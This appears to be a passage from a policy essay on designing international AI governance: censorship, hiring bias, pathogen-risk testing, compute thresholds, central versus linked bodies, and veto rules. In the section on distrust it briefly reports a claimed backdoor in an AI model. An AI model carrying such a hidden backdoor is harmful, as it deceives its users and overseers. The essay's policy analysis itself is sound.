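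A chatbot that refuses to discuss Tiananmen generally breaks no Western law, because Western law seldom requires a chatbot to answer anything. A broad regulator could ban such refusals, in which case China would leave, or declare them acceptable, which Western parliaments would hate. A body with opt-outs could require a notice that Chinese law shaped the model's answers. But the developer doesn't control how others present a downloaded model, so the notice would have to go in the documentation, where most users would never see it.

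Suppose the hiring software passes 320 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 equally qualified women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the software would fail a common minimum of 80%. Under opt-outs, every country would get the same 75% figure, but the EU might demand a correction while the US government demanded nothing. The German firm would usually be responsible, since it chose the model and built the hiring tool.

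Under the narrow and linked designs, a woman in Hamburg would rely on European equality law and a woman in Chicago on Illinois law. Both would keep the protections they have today but gain no new ones.

In the pathogen case, suppose that 30 of 100 novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with the model's help, compared with 5 of 100 without it. Whether anyone runs this test before release depends partly on the compute threshold. The model's training compute is five times the EU's threshold, so its developer would have to assess the risk before offering it in Europe. But it is only half the compact's lower threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, so a body that relied on that threshold alone would miss the model. Scher and colleagues' treaty would have forbidden the developer to train it.

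If a model must be tested before release, someone in China must have the power to delay the release. China's binding rules may not cover publishing weights, so Beijing would have to extend its own law to cover it under any of the four designs.

If the weights are public, no regulator can recall them. A regulator could still warn governments, ask websites to remove the files and tell companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders more carefully. The compact's rules for importing countries could stop a hospital from using the model, but not a terrorist who has already downloaded it.

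Each government would also doubt the other's results. According to Tsinghua CISS, American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese open-weight models. A Chinese vulnerability database reported a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned Claude internally.

Open weights make this distrust easier to manage for the American side, because its testers can download the Chinese model and repeat the test. Since Chinese testers can't do this with a closed American model, a fair arrangement would need to give them another way to check it, such as a neutral laboratory, which the linked design doesn't yet include.

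### Central authority against many bodies

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares one central body with many, using the history of trade and environmental treaties. Its best example of central authority is the World Trade Organization (WTO). Negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures because they feared breaking WTO rules.

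A central body also costs less to run and to take part in than several separate ones. Several bodies would each have to hire scarce AI experts, and poorer countries and campaign groups would struggle to send people to every meeting.

However, central bodies are slow to create. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In a later round, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. If AI talks began in January 2027 and took as long as the later round, they would finish in August 2034.

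A single body can also be rigid, and it may be easier for companies to capture because they have only one place to lobby. Cihon and colleagues concede that powerful actors can also capture a system split among many bodies, since they can afford to attend every forum.

Cihon and colleagues also describe a choice between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that a US president could join without Senate approval, and the United States later left anyway. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body for a set of related subjects could work, but that a bad one would be worse than many separate bodies because it could block better attempts.

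Later events mostly support their caution. In September 2024, Belfield described 10<sup>26</sup> operations as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. A treaty with that threshold would not have covered DeepSeek-V3, released three months later, and would have needed revision almost immediately.

Even a strong central institution can lose much of its power when its most powerful member turns against it. The World Trade Organization's appeals body, for example, stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

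The workload of following several bodies is an argument for centralisation. A small African ministry may now have to follow the UN dialogue, WAICO, the ITU and a network of testing institutes with the same few officials. Cihon and colleagues suggested watching whether separate bodies contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps on their own. The US-China incident channel fills one gap, but nobody has filled a larger one, the inspection of frontier laboratories.

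Linked bodies are therefore the better choice for now, if they at least use the same definitions. Otherwise a "serious incident" reported in Beijing could mean something different in Brussels. Cihon and colleagues' suggestions for a central body, such as adding subjects in modules and setting expiry dates for rules, would also suit the core.

### People harmed now

A core limited to catastrophic risks would do nothing for a worker wrongly rejected by software or a Uyghur flagged by a camera. Critics can fairly say that it puts possible future victims ahead of existing ones.

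The broader designs would probably not help these people either, since the United States would resist a common limit on bias and China would keep inspectors out of Xinjiang. European and national laws would still apply. This only partly answers the objection, because governments have limited attention and few skilled testers, and a new body could draw both away from discrimination cases.

The charter could reduce the damage by stating that passing a safety test gives no right to enter a market. The EU could then reject a model on privacy or discrimination grounds even if it had passed every test for biological risk.

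### Working with a government that censors

The Human Rights Foundation, an American campaign group, objects that cooperation could make repression look respectable. In July 2026 it urged caution about any US-China deal on AI, because Beijing has silenced the journalists, lawyers and labour advocates who might challenge its use of the technology (HRF, 2026). It argued that the lack of visible opposition in China is not evidence of public consent.

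*U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) suggests that Washington may now be closer to Beijing than to most Western democracies on government use of algorithms. The two could jointly resist limits on such uses, or their police could share information. A safety partnership that developed this way would directly harm the people HRF wants to protect.

Supporters of talks reply that cooperating on a shared danger does not mean approving of the other government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* calls cooperation a strategic choice and warns that if the United States stays away, others will write the rules without American input. In Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former US officials say the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses.

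The Cold War offers some support for this reply. The United States signed arms control treaties with the Soviet Union while criticising its treatment of dissidents. Both countries also signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975, and Soviet dissidents then cited its human rights promises when they challenged their own government.

That history justifies talking to Beijing, but some forms of cooperation could still do harm. The core should exclude police work and surveillance, and it should report which specific danger it tested, such as help with making pathogens. A general "safe AI" certificate would help companies sell censored chatbots or surveillance systems abroad.

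### Vetoes and a mandate that could grow

Even a narrow mandate may not stay narrow. The GCSP article notes approvingly that international rules for aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance began with practical steps and then expanded. An AI body's mandate could grow the same way to cover "false information" at China's request, bias at Europe's or distillation at America's.

A fixed list of subjects would prevent this but could leave out a new danger, so the charter needs separate voting rules for adding a subject and for improving an existing test.

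*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains why large countries would demand a veto over new rules. Without one, other members could vote to slow down a chip or model that only one country uses, or to force the leading country to share its technology. But *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that veto holders in the nuclear system can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions.

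A compromise would let large members block new rules but not findings against them. Suppose a future body has 100 votes, with 26 each for the United States, China and the EU and 22 for everyone else:

| Decision | Votes needed | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a subject | 75 | Any one of the three |
| Update an existing test | 60 | Two of the three, or one with most of the smaller members |
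| Publish a test result | None, unless 75 votes are cast to withhold it | Only all three together |

The EU's share matters because without it the United States and China could hide a result that embarrassed them both. Smaller countries would reasonably object to having 22 votes among them. They might accept this allocation if any one of them could demand a test of a model in use on its territory.

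Appointment rules need as much care as voting rules. To prevent a repeat of the World Trade Organization's paralysis, inspectors could stay in office until members agreed on their successors.

Members would also have to agree on what the listed subjects mean. A Chinese delegate might argue that "biological risk" includes a chatbot's claims about the origin of COVID-19. If a simple majority could settle that question, political content could enter the mandate without a formal amendment. Settling such a dispute should therefore take the same 75 votes as adding a subject, so that the United States or the EU could block a broader reading.
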